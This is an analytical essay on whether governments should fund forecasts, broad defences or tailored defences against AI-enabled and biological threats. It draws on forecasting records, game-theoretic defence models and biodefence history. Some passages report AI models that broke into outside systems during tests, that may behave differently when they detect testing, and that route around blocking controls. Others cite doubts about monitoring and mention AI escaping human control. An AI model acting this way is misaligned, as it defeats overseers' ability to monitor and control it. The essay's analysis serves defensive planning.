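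The same thing happened in the next round of forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. It reached that level in April 2026, eight months early. For a defence that takes 15 months to prepare, an error of that size removes more than half the preparation time.

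The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Experts had also disagreed widely. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

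A few forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a very rapid path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. They had expected AI to score 85% on a test of fixing real software by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than they had predicted. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were also only a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

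An error that always runs in the same direction is easier to correct than a random one. A planner who knew that superforecasters tended to predict dates that were too late could move those dates earlier. Todd says he adjusted his own method by the end of 2025 and became more accurate. But if progress slowed, a planner who kept making this correction would start buying defences too early.

Averaging many people's forecasts doesn't solve this problem. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, previously helped run a forecasting tournament for American intelligence with tens of thousands of participants. Schneider and Hauser (2023), in *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*, quote him as saying that the simple average of a large group did better than a panel of experts discussing the question. Averaging works because people's mistakes cancel out, so when nearly everyone underestimates AI, the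 average does too.

These scores also mostly measure how well people forecast the pace of AI progress, whereas a government choosing between tailored defences needs to know which harm will come. AI did far better on tests than most people expected, yet Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A good record of forecasting FrontierMath scores therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can tell threat A from threat B, and nothing in these results supports a figure as high as the 80% in the invented example.

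### What tests of dangerous abilities tell defenders

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and outside reviewers sometimes check the results. These results are more direct evidence than a survey, but even the developers find them hard to interpret.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report concluding that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this conclusion that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought it was probably correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also thought the evidence fell far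 short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

That last doubt greatly reduces the value of the "low" verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's methods give a "low" verdict 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who put the chance of high risk at 10% before the verdict should then lower it only to about 7.6%. If the methods gave a "low" verdict in only 10% of high-risk cases, the chance would fall to about 1.2%.

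A verdict that depends on the models' limited abilities also goes out of date as the models improve. The review appeared three months after the period it covered. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

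The evidence on automated AI research is just as hard to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is of limited use to defenders if the company and its reviewer can't be sure whether models have crossed it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) points out part of the difficulty, which is that Anthropic's best tests in this area had saturated. A test can't distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one once both score close to the maximum.

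Outsiders see even less. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, so a hospital or water company learns that the risk is low but can't see the facts that would help it judge how long that will last. More openness would not remove all the uncertainty, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers both found several plausible explanations for much of the redacted evidence.

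Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, after a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. It found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, that came to light only in August, while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident is a good argument for outside review, since METR's request led to its discovery, and it shows that a warning can arrive seven months after the event.

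Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two further limitations that matter for defenders. Abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, which would make tests of one model a poor guide to the next. Models may also detect when they are being tested more often than the company believes, so they may behave differently in use.

Even a perfect test would measure only what a model can do. If the same model is good at both hacking and biology, threats A and B both look more likely, which doesn't help a government choose between them. To choose, it needs intelligence about which tools attackers are using, whom they are targeting and what they are trying to buy. For example, the British finding that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses showed defenders what to fix. But it described current attacks, not future ones, and attackers who know they are being watched may try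 to mislead.

### Whether to pay for forecasts or defences first

One argument for funding forecasts and intelligence first is that many people can use the same information. Every hospital needs its own backups, but one accurate report about a new kind of attack can guide thousands of hospitals. Better methods are also available. Sarma and colleagues devote five of their eight recommendations to improving forecasts and monitoring. They want outsiders to challenge the assumptions of influential forecasting models, as researchers do in climate science, and forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose progress they predict. They also want AI companies to measure how much of their research AI is doing, using a common format, because outsiders could otherwise only guess at it from indirect signs.

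The main counterargument is that better forecasts may come too late. Sarma and colleagues themselves accept that the uncertainty may not resolve before governments have to make important decisions. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, while a programme to measure forecasters' accuracy on five-year questions would take five years to produce its first results. More research also doesn't always bring agreement. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

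Matheny ran forecasting tournaments before moving to RAND, where he describes decision making under deep uncertainty as the approach for problems that nobody can forecast precisely. He told Schneider and Hauser that leading researchers agreed AI might pose an extinction risk but agreed much less on when or how, whether through cyberweapons, biological weapons, disinformation or misalignment. He therefore suggested measures that help without a detailed forecast, such as better safety testing, tighter security at AI laboratories and caution about releasing models that nobody can recall.

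In the invented table, at a probability of 0.6, the agency's report is worth 10.8, slightly more than the 10 gained by spending the same money to reduce the broad defence's loss by 10 under every threat. If the report has only a 50% chance of arriving before the government must decide, its value falls to 5.4 and improving the broad defence is clearly the better purchase. Buying both is worth less than the sum of their separate values, because a wrong guess does less damage when the broad defence is better, which cuts the value of a timely report from 10.8 to 5.2.

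The best candidates for early funding are therefore quick, repeated observations that bear on a decision someone is about to make, such as reports on current attacks and tests of whether a defence works. Another survey about the date of AGI usually doesn't help with such decisions, because few defenders could say what they would do differently if the median moved by five years. Long-range forecasts are still useful for pointing out possibilities that planners have missed, which is how Sarma and colleagues recommend using them. They compare this to military planning for a war over Taiwan, which goes ahead without agreement on how likely the war is.

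### Warnings that nobody can act on

Information reduces losses only if someone can respond to it. Suppose the defence tailored to A were no better against A than the broad one, leaving a loss of 40. At a probability of 0.6, the value of a perfect forecast would fall from 24 to 6, and the remaining 6 would come entirely from the cases in which B was coming. If neither tailored defence existed, the government would buy the broad defence regardless of the forecast, so the forecast would be worth nothing.

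Spending on designs, factories and trained staff also makes intelligence more valuable. If engineers could use a warning of threat C to build a defence that left a loss of only 10, the value of a perfect forecast would rise from 24 to 32. The cryptography warning of December 2026 was useful largely because replacement standards already existed. A reliable warning of an AI takeover would be harder to use, given Christiano's doubts about every current method of controlling a superintelligence. Its main value would be in persuading people to slow down, which requires a way to slow down that governments and companies would adopt.

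People may also fail to act on a correct warning even when they can. Matheny told Schneider and Hauser that biologists and doctors had warned for decades that the United States was vulnerable to infectious disease. Covid then killed more than a million Americans. In 2023, he thought the country still hadn't made the investments that would meaningfully reduce the risk of another pandemic.

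## What changes when attackers choose after seeing the defence

A correct warning can become wrong once someone acts on it, because attackers, unlike storms or failing disks, can respond to the defence. If a government learns that attackers are planning attack A and buys the defence tailored to A, the attackers may switch to B.

The expected losses in earlier sections used the same probabilities for every defence, which is reasonable when the government's purchase doesn't affect which threat arrives. A planner who gives threat A an 80% chance expects a loss of 26 with the defence tailored to A. But if attackers can see that defence and switch to another method, the chance of A may fall to almost nothing once the government has bought it. The planner would then need a different set of probabilities for each defence, rather than a fixed chance for each threat.

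Suppose an attacker can see the defence, can carry out any of the three threats in the invented loss table, and wants to do as much harm as possible:

| Defence | Attacker's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | C | 50 |
| Tailored to A | B or C | 90 |
| Tailored to B | A or C | 90 |

These are the largest losses in each row, so the worst-case rule describes this attacker accurately. If the attacker hasn't thought of C either, the broad defence loses only 40, while the tailored ones still lose 90.

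### A risk assessment that treated terrorists like earthquakes

The US Department of Homeland Security finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. It ranked 28 agents, 27 of them natural pathogens and one an engineered, drug-resistant form of anthrax. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how it worked. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as terrorists choosing a particular target, choosing a particular pathogen and obtaining it. Computer models multiplied these probabilities along each possible sequence of events, then multiplied the result by the harm that sequence would cause. Engineers use the same method to study accidents at nuclear reactors.

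The department had asked for an outside review of its assessment, and the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) was highly critical. It found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected that the assessment modelled terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that didn't depend on how much harm each attack could do.

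Parnell and colleagues, who all served on the review committee, compare this with the September 11 attacks. Experts using the same method would have assigned one small probability to al-Qaeda targeting the World Trade Center and another to it using planes as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, making the threat look insignificant.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because multiplying small probabilities is fine if analysts then add up all the possible attacks. The mistake is to keep the probabilities fixed when the defence changes. Under the department's method, stockpiling a vaccine against the top-ranked pathogen would reduce the calculated risk even if terrorists would switch to another one.

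The council recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until the department fixed it. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the department promised to adopt the recommendations that were credible and substantiated.

The chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out several alternatives. The cheapest is red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. This shows officials what they have overlooked, but it doesn't tell them how to divide a budget. For that, the chapter suggests replacing the terrorists' probabilities with choices, and one of its models has three stages:

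1. The government invests in defences that are too large to hide.
2. The attacker sees them and chooses whichever attack will now do the most damage.
3. The government limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. For example, it can give people an anthrax vaccine only if it stockpiled one in the first stage.

According to the chapter, this approach is very conservative because the government prepares for the worst possible attack, but good managers do exactly that. That doesn't always justify the approach, because preparing for the worst attack can be a poor use of money if nobody is trying to carry it out. As noted in the chapter, the defender does better than the model predicts when an attacker has a goal other than doing the most damage. For instance, criminals who want a ransom will often pass up a more destructive attack that pays less.

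### Attackers who do their own research

Publishing a risk ranking can make it wrong. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the government may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may not work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely do not happen.

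Attackers can find things out for themselves, so keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B has a 60% chance. The attacker can carry out only one and wants it to succeed. A successful attack kills a million people if the government has done nothing. The government can protect heavily against one attack, cutting deaths from that attack to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

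B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so a best-guess planner would protect heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and the attacker will then try A. The expected deaths with heavy protection against B are:

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

With partial protection against both attacks, the figure is 144,000. The same calculation for the three kinds of research that Brown and Cox consider gives:

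| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths, heavy protection against B | Expected deaths, partial protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both would work.) The tailored choice is twice as good against an ignorant attacker and much worse against a well-informed one. The government may not know which kind it faces, however good its experts are. Brown and Cox recommend listing all the probabilities the attacker might act on and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here, that is partial protection against both attacks.

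By their own figures, better information for attackers raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, because an attacker who can check both plans never picks one that will fail. They also suggest that this information can reduce the threat, but they base that on the chance of any attack, which falls from 100% to 72% because the attacker gives up 28% of the time.

The NCSC's November 2026 report showed that AI makes this sort of research easier, at least in computer security. That moves attackers down the table, towards the rows where partial protection does better.

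### How hijackers responded to metal detectors

American airports began installing metal detectors in January 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Hijackers and kidnappers want many of the same things, such as ransoms, the release of prisoners and publicity, so one method can replace the other.

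The attack that replaces a blocked one can be worse. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did. Similarly, when the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on embassy grounds became less common, but attacks on diplomats elsewhere increased.

Attackers also found ways past the detectors. Some hijackers carried plastic guns, and others threatened to set themselves alight with bottles of liquid they said was flammable. A tailored defence can therefore lose value when attackers change targets, and lose more when they learn to beat it.

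A review of five studies suggests that when tighter airport security prevented a hijacking, roughly one attack of another kind replaced it. On average, tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings and about seven more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, according to a summary by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes. The effect on the total number of attacks was not statistically significant.

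The detectors may still have been worth the money. The review counted attacks without weighing the harm they did, and preventing hijackings as deadly as those of September 11, 2001 would have outweighed many extra kidnappings. Four of the five studies used data that ended in 1988, well before those hijackings. The total also wasn't statistically significant, so the true effect could have been a modest gain or loss.

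AI-assisted hackers can probably switch methods more easily than the hijackers could. If one flaw has been patched, the same software can try the next within minutes. A group that has spent years learning to grow one pathogen can't change plans as quickly. Attackers' ability to adapt is therefore a stronger argument for broad defences in computer security than in biology.

### When a tailored defence still works

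A tailored defence remains a good choice if few attackers can switch. Suppose they prefer A, and let k be the chance that they are able to use B or C instead. The expected losses in the invented table are then:

Tailored to A: 10(1 − k) + 90k = 10 + 80k

Broad: 40(1 − k) + 50k = 40 + 10k

The tailored defence is better when k is below about 43%. The airport studies suggest a much higher figure for hijackers, but k could be low for an attack that needs rare materials or years of training.

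Tailoring can also be worthwhile when every attacker can switch, provided the blocked attack is much worse than the alternatives. For example, a government would greatly reduce harm by pushing terrorists from engineered pandemics to fraud. Suppose that B and C would each do only 30 units of harm with no defence, instead of 100, while every defence stays as effective as before. An attacker facing the defence tailored to A would choose B or C and do 27 units of harm, whereas one facing the broad defence would choose A and do 40.

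Secrecy is another way to rescue tailored defences. Suppose that only A and B are possible, and the government secretly tosses a coin to decide which tailored defence to buy. Whichever threat the attacker chooses, the average loss is:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50

The secret mix therefore beats any broad defence that loses more than 50 under either threat, such as the weaker one from earlier sections, which loses 60. The mix doesn't beat the original broad defence, which loses 40. It also depends heavily on secrecy, since a 25% chance that the attacker discovers which defence the government bought raises the average loss to 60. If the attacker can use C, the mix loses 90 every time.

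Security agencies use chance in this way. Liu, Di and colleagues (2019) list several examples in *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets*, including software that varied the checkpoints and patrols at Los Angeles airport and the patrol schedules of the US Coast Guard. This works because patrols can move from day to day. A government can't change which vaccine factory it owns that often, so the method suits inspections, monitoring and the choice of which systems to test more than large, slow investments.

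Defensive spending can also reveal which sites are weak. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) examines a defender who knows where the weak sites are and has to spend before the attacker chooses a target. Protecting a weak site reduces the harm if it is attacked, but new guards may also show the attacker that the site was worth attacking. A measure that covers every site, such as a software update sent to all hospitals, reveals much less about which ones are weak.

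### Storms and attackers call for different budgets

A government facing chance rather than an opponent should generally spend its money where each dollar prevents the most expected harm. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) proves this for a simple model in which every extra dollar spent at a site reduces the damage there by the same amount. Against an attacker, the best policy in the same model is to spread the money so that the most vulnerable site is as safe as possible.

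In an invented example, a disaster would do 100 units of harm at one port and 80 at another. The government has a budget of 10 units, and each unit spent reduces the harm by 6 at the first port or 4 at the second.

| Spending at first port / second port | Average loss, storm equally likely at either | Loss, attacker chooses the port |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 60 | 80 |
| 6 / 4 | 64 | 64 |

Concentrating the money saves 4 units against storms but costs 16 against an attacker, who goes to the unprotected port.

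The example also shows why attackers strengthen the case for breadth. Suppose the government could spend one more unit either on defending the ports or on intelligence that reduced the harm at both. Against storms, spending it on the first port would reduce the average loss by 3. Against an attacker, the government would have to split it between the ports to keep them equally safe, and the loss would fall by only 2.4. Intelligence that reduced the harm at each port by 2.7 would therefore be the better use of the unit against attackers but not against storms.

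*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) gives a general method for finding the best allocation in problems like this one. The method covers separate sites, measures that protect all of them, such as border security and intelligence, and cases where the defender is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer. It also covers threats that come partly from attackers and partly from nature, such as disease.

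*Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) models a defender who can pay for protection against terrorism only, natural disasters only, or both together, while a terrorist decides how hard to attack. When joint protection is cheap enough, the defender relies on it alone. As it gets more expensive, the defender adds whichever separate kind is more cost-effective. The defender stops buying joint protection once a unit of it costs more than one unit of each separate kind combined.

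If protection against terrorism cost 3 per unit and protection against disasters cost 5, joint protection would not be worth buying at more than 8 per unit. That limit makes sense when these are the only two hazards. It is probably too low for AI threats, because a broad defence might also protect against hazards nobody has identified, which the two separate defences would not.

Hausken and colleagues also find that a defender whose costs are low enough compared with the attacker's should move first and let the attacker see its defences, because this can prevent the attack altogether. In the loss table, suppose that attackers act only if they can do at least 60 units of harm. The broad defence then deters every attack, because it limits the harm to 50. Neither tailored defence deters an attacker who can switch. A government may therefore want to publicise its broad defences and keep quiet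 about its tailored ones.

Politicians may prefer tailored defences that voters can see. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models governments that divide their money between visible measures against one tactic and general measures that voters can't see. For example, voters notice airport scanners when they fly, but few know whether a hospital has tested its backups. The mix that wins elections can therefore differ from the one that keeps people safest.

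### A model of versatile defences

A security team can work on fraudulent emails one week and ransomware the next, but an email filter works only on email. In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026) calculate how much that flexibility is worth. In a General Lotto game, two sides divide their resources between several contests, and the side that commits more to a contest wins it. Each side can vary its commitments at random, as long as their total stays within its budget on average.

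In this version, each contest is a type of attack. The attacker has a separate budget for each type and needs to win only one contest, so the defender has to win them all. The attacker does best by concentrating on one type at a time, chosen at random.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn solve the game exactly for two types of attack. The first step is to calculate α, the relative strength of the attacker:

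α = Y₁ ÷ (X₁ + s·w₁·X₂) + Y₂ ÷ ((1 − s)·w₂·X₂)

Y₁ and Y₂ are the attacker's budgets for the two types. X₁ is a specialised defence that works only against the first type, and X₂ is a versatile one. The defender assigns a share s of the versatile defence to the first type and the rest to the second, and w₁ and w₂ are its effectiveness against each. Each half of the formula divides an attack by the defence that meets it. The defender chooses the s that makes α as small as possible. The chance that the defence holds is then:

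1 − α ÷ 2, if α is at most 1

1 ÷ (2α), if α is more than 1

For example, suppose the attacker has 1.9 units for the first type of attack and 0.1 for the second, and the defender has 2 units in total. The defender can divide them between two specialised defences or put everything into a versatile one:

| Defence | α | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialised, 1 unit each | 2 | 25% |
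| Two specialised, 1.9 and 0.1 units | 2 | 25% |
| Two specialised, 1.63 and 0.37 units (best split) | 1.44 | 35% |
| Two specialised, 0.37 and 1.63 units (best split reversed) | 5.15 | 10% |
| Versatile, fully effective | 1.44 | 35% |
| Versatile, 72% as effective | about 2 | 25% |

A versatile defence beats the even split if it is at least about 72% as effective as the specialised ones. But even a fully effective versatile defence only equals the best split, so a defender who knew the attacker's budgets before buying would have no reason to prefer it. More surprisingly, in the second row, matching the attacker's spending, with 95% of the money on the first type and 5% on the second, is no better than ignoring it. Golany and colleagues likewise find that spending in proportion to risk, though common in practice, is not the best policy against either storms or attackers.

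Versatility helps here because the defender can decide later how to divide the resource. The formula assumes that the defender knows both of the attacker's budgets when choosing s. If a defender with the 72% effective versatile resource never learned them and divided it evenly, the chance of holding would fall to 18%, lower than with two specialised defences. Versatile staff are therefore more useful to an organisation that also has good intelligence about current attacks. If the attacker's two budgets were equal, an even split would already be best, and versatility would add nothing.

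The model suits people and equipment that can do only one job at a time. It understates the value of defences such as memory-safe code, which protects against many attacks at once without anyone assigning it. The exact result also covers only two types of attack. For five types, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn give upper and lower limits on the defender's chance. The limits almost coincided in their numerical tests, but they have not proved that the limits are always this close.

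### Putting adaptive attackers into robust decision making

Analysts using robust decision making can include an attacker in each simulated future instead of treating attacks as random. They vary the attacker's goals, budget and skills, what the attacker can see, and how easily the attacker can switch attacks. The simulated attacker then sees the defence plan before attacking.

The results can change a great deal when attackers choose after seeing the defence. Suppose there are 100 simulated futures, each with one attacker, and that 80 of the attackers prefer attack A, 10 prefer B and 10 prefer C. A defence is good enough if it keeps the loss to 50 or less, the most the government will accept. If no attacker reacts to the defence, the one tailored to A is good enough in 80 futures. If half of each group can see the defence and switch to the most harmful attack, the tailored defence is good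 enough in only 40. The broad defence is good enough in all 100 futures in both cases.

Scenario discovery would then identify which kinds of attackers, as well as which threats, make a plan fail. For instance, a plan might fail whenever attackers can test the defence in advance and change methods within a month. Officials could debate whether real attackers can do that, and intelligence agencies could look for evidence.

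Researchers have been combining the two approaches for some time. In *Robust Stochastic Games and Applications to Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Kardeş (2005) developed a method for planning against an adaptive opponent when much else is also uncertain. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* uses "level-k" modelling, which assumes that people think only a limited number of steps ahead about each other. Brown and Cox's advice to guard against every set of probabilities that an attacker might act on would also fit easily into the method.

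A simulated attacker can use only the attacks that someone has programmed. Red teams partly solve this problem, because their members can try attacks the modellers missed, and analysts can then add those attacks to the simulation. AI models may also be able to find some of these attacks, since two of them found an unplanned way into the AI Security Institute's simulated network.

### AI threats that involve no strategist

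*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) separates two kinds of computer failure in a financial system that relies on AI agents. The first kind is accidental, and its cause is unrelated to the defence. A developer might send a faulty update to every agent, a shared software library might contain a flaw, or a wrong setting might cause trouble only when the system is busy. These failures can be enormous if many companies use the same model, but nobody aims them at the weakest point, so it makes sense to assign them fixed probabilities. In the second kind, an attacker studies the system and decides what to hit and when.

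Nagaraj and Lee show that a defence against the first kind can fail against the second. In their model, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection by concentrating on irreversible actions, such as transferring money that cannot be recovered, where detection comes too late to help. They conclude that the only effective response is to prevent such actions. Their figures are illustrative, so the model shows how this could happen but not how large the effect would be.

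They also argue that past attacks are a poor guide to the worst ones. Most recorded attackers were criminals who wanted money and chose easy targets, and banks absorbed the losses. A state that wanted to cause chaos might attack the best-defended shared system despite the cost. A record of small thefts could therefore look reassuring even though it is almost no help in judging that danger.

An AI agent's deletion of the wrong files is usually an accident of the first kind, like a natural outbreak of disease. AI systems that pursue their tasks recklessly, like the Anthropic models that broke into outside systems during tests, are harder to classify. A model that looks for another route when a control blocks the first one is reacting to the defence, whatever its goal, so a planner should treat it more like a burglar than a storm. An AI deliberately trying to escape human control would be fully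 strategic.

Most planners face a mixture. Suppose that, if the next threat is an accident, it will be A with a probability of 80% and B or C with a probability of 10% each. Let r be the chance that it comes instead from an attacker who can see the defence and switch. The expected losses are:

Tailored to A: 26(1 − r) + 90r = 26 + 64r

Broad: 41(1 − r) + 50r = 41 + 9r

The tailored defence is better only when r is below about 27%. A company worried mainly about faulty updates to its own AI agents could reasonably build a safeguard for the failure it considers most likely. If it is worried mainly about criminals, it should usually choose the broad defence, even if its planner is right about accidents 80% of the time.

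## What broad and pathogen-specific countermeasures have delivered in biodefence

Governments have prepared for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease with both broad and tailored measures. The United States has spent billions of dollars on both types since someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. Biodefence therefore provides the longest record of how choosing between them has turned out.

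### Four sources of breadth

A biological defence can be broad for four quite different reasons:

- **One product works against many pathogens.** Antibiotics do this by attacking structures that many bacteria share. Viruses have less in common, so a drug that acts on many of them may be weak against each one.
- **Developers can retarget a platform quickly.** A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine carries genetic instructions for making part of a virus, and developers can aim it at a new virus by changing the instructions. Each vaccine is still tailored, so it protects nobody until someone has made and tested it.
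- **Scientists study a prototype from each virus family.** What they learn about one virus gives them a head start against its relatives, but little help outside the family. Companies rarely pay for this work, because few customers want a vaccine against a virus that isn't spreading.
- **Physical measures block particles whatever they contain.** Respirators and air cleaners work on the first day of an outbreak. They don't create immunity, however, so people have to keep using them.

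### Stockpiles against anthrax and smallpox

The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years under the Project BioShield Act to buy countermeasures that had few other customers. In one of the first contracts, the government promised a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. It cancelled the contract two years later, after VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable and missed a deadline.

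Officials kept buying an older anthrax vaccine from another company, Emergent BioSolutions. The New York Times reported in 2021 that these purchases had taken up nearly half of the national stockpile's roughly $500 million annual budget for most of the previous decade. Meanwhile, the government never replaced most of the about 85 million N95 respirators it had handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic, and hospitals ran short when COVID-19 arrived.

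The anthrax vaccine may still have been a sensible purchase, since insurance can be worth buying even if it is never needed. Suppose, for illustration, that the vaccine costs $250 million a year and would prevent $50 billion of harm in a large attack. It would pay for itself if the chance of such an attack were at least 0.5% a year. But antibiotics also work against anthrax, and hospitals stock them anyway. If antibiotics would prevent most of the harm and the vaccine only another $10 billion, the threshold would rise to 2.5% a year.

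The US smallpox vaccine stockpile has been unexpectedly useful against mpox, a related virus. Smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories, but the United States holds enough vaccine for everyone in the country. The government had spent more than $1 billion on a newer and safer smallpox vaccine before mpox infected about 30,000 Americans in 2022. In American studies, two doses of that vaccine reduced the risk of mpox by 66% to 89%.

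However, the United States had let about 20 million doses of that vaccine expire, and only about 2,400 usable ones were in the country when the outbreak began. Regulators had approved the stockpiled smallpox drug, tecovirimat, on the basis of animal experiments, because infecting people with smallpox to test a drug would be unethical. In a later trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it healed mpox sores no faster than a placebo. The drug might still work against smallpox, which is a different disease, but the result shows how uncertain a stockpiled product can be when nobody has tested it on the disease in people.

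### The search for broad-spectrum drugs

The Pentagon tried to avoid buying a separate product for each pathogen. In its 2006 defence review, it planned to spend more than $1.5 billion over five years on broad-spectrum countermeasures against genetically engineered weapons. The plan became the Transformational Medical Technologies Initiative.

The initiative did not produce a licensed broad-spectrum drug in those five years. Its most advanced products included two drugs from AVI BioPharma, one for Ebola and one for the related Marburg virus. They shared a chemical platform, but each was built for its own target. In 2010, the Pentagon gave AVI a contract worth up to $291 million to develop both. The Pentagon dropped the Ebola drug in 2012 to save money, less than two years before the largest Ebola epidemic in history began in West Africa.

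The antiviral remdesivir provides a more direct measure of how much less effective a broad treatment can be than a tailored one. It interferes with the way many viruses copy their genetic material. In a trial during the 2018–20 Ebola outbreak in the Congo, 53% of patients given remdesivir died, compared with 34% and 35% of those given two antibody treatments designed for that species of Ebola virus. The difference was so large that the researchers stopped giving patients remdesivir.

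Yet remdesivir was ready when COVID-19 appeared, while the Ebola antibodies were useless against the new disease. In an American trial, hospital patients on remdesivir typically recovered in 10 days instead of 15. A much larger international trial found at most a small effect on deaths. A broad antiviral can therefore be a helpful stopgap, but it shouldn't be expected to work as well as a treatment designed for the disease.

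Antivirals for future threats also lack a market. A company can sell an antibiotic every day, but a drug for viruses that may never spread would sell only in an emergency. Fist and colleagues want the US government to promise to buy broad-spectrum antivirals so that companies have a reason to develop them.

### Messenger RNA and COVID-19

Vaccine platforms have a much better record than broad-spectrum antivirals. A volunteer received the first dose of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In their first large trials, the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines prevented about 94% and 95% of symptomatic cases, so the companies did not have to give up efficacy to move quickly.

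Part of this speed came from work on related viruses. American government scientists had already learned how to stabilise the spike protein of MERS, another coronavirus, and both companies used the same change in their vaccines. Without that earlier work, a fast platform might have delivered a worse vaccine. A platform also can't make up for gaps in biological knowledge. Decades of work on HIV have not produced an effective vaccine, despite faster manufacturing.

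Funding the science behind mRNA vaccines before the pandemic cost the US government far less than buying the doses. Lalani and colleagues (BMJ, 2023) counted $31.9 billion of US public spending on mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, of which about $337 million was spent before the pandemic and $29.2 billion went on buying doses.

The platform's main weakness was delay. Regulators authorised the first vaccine 326 days after the sequence appeared, by which time about 1.5 million people had died. The vaccines also became less effective at preventing infection as the virus changed, but still protected well against severe illness.

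### A test of the 100 Days Mission

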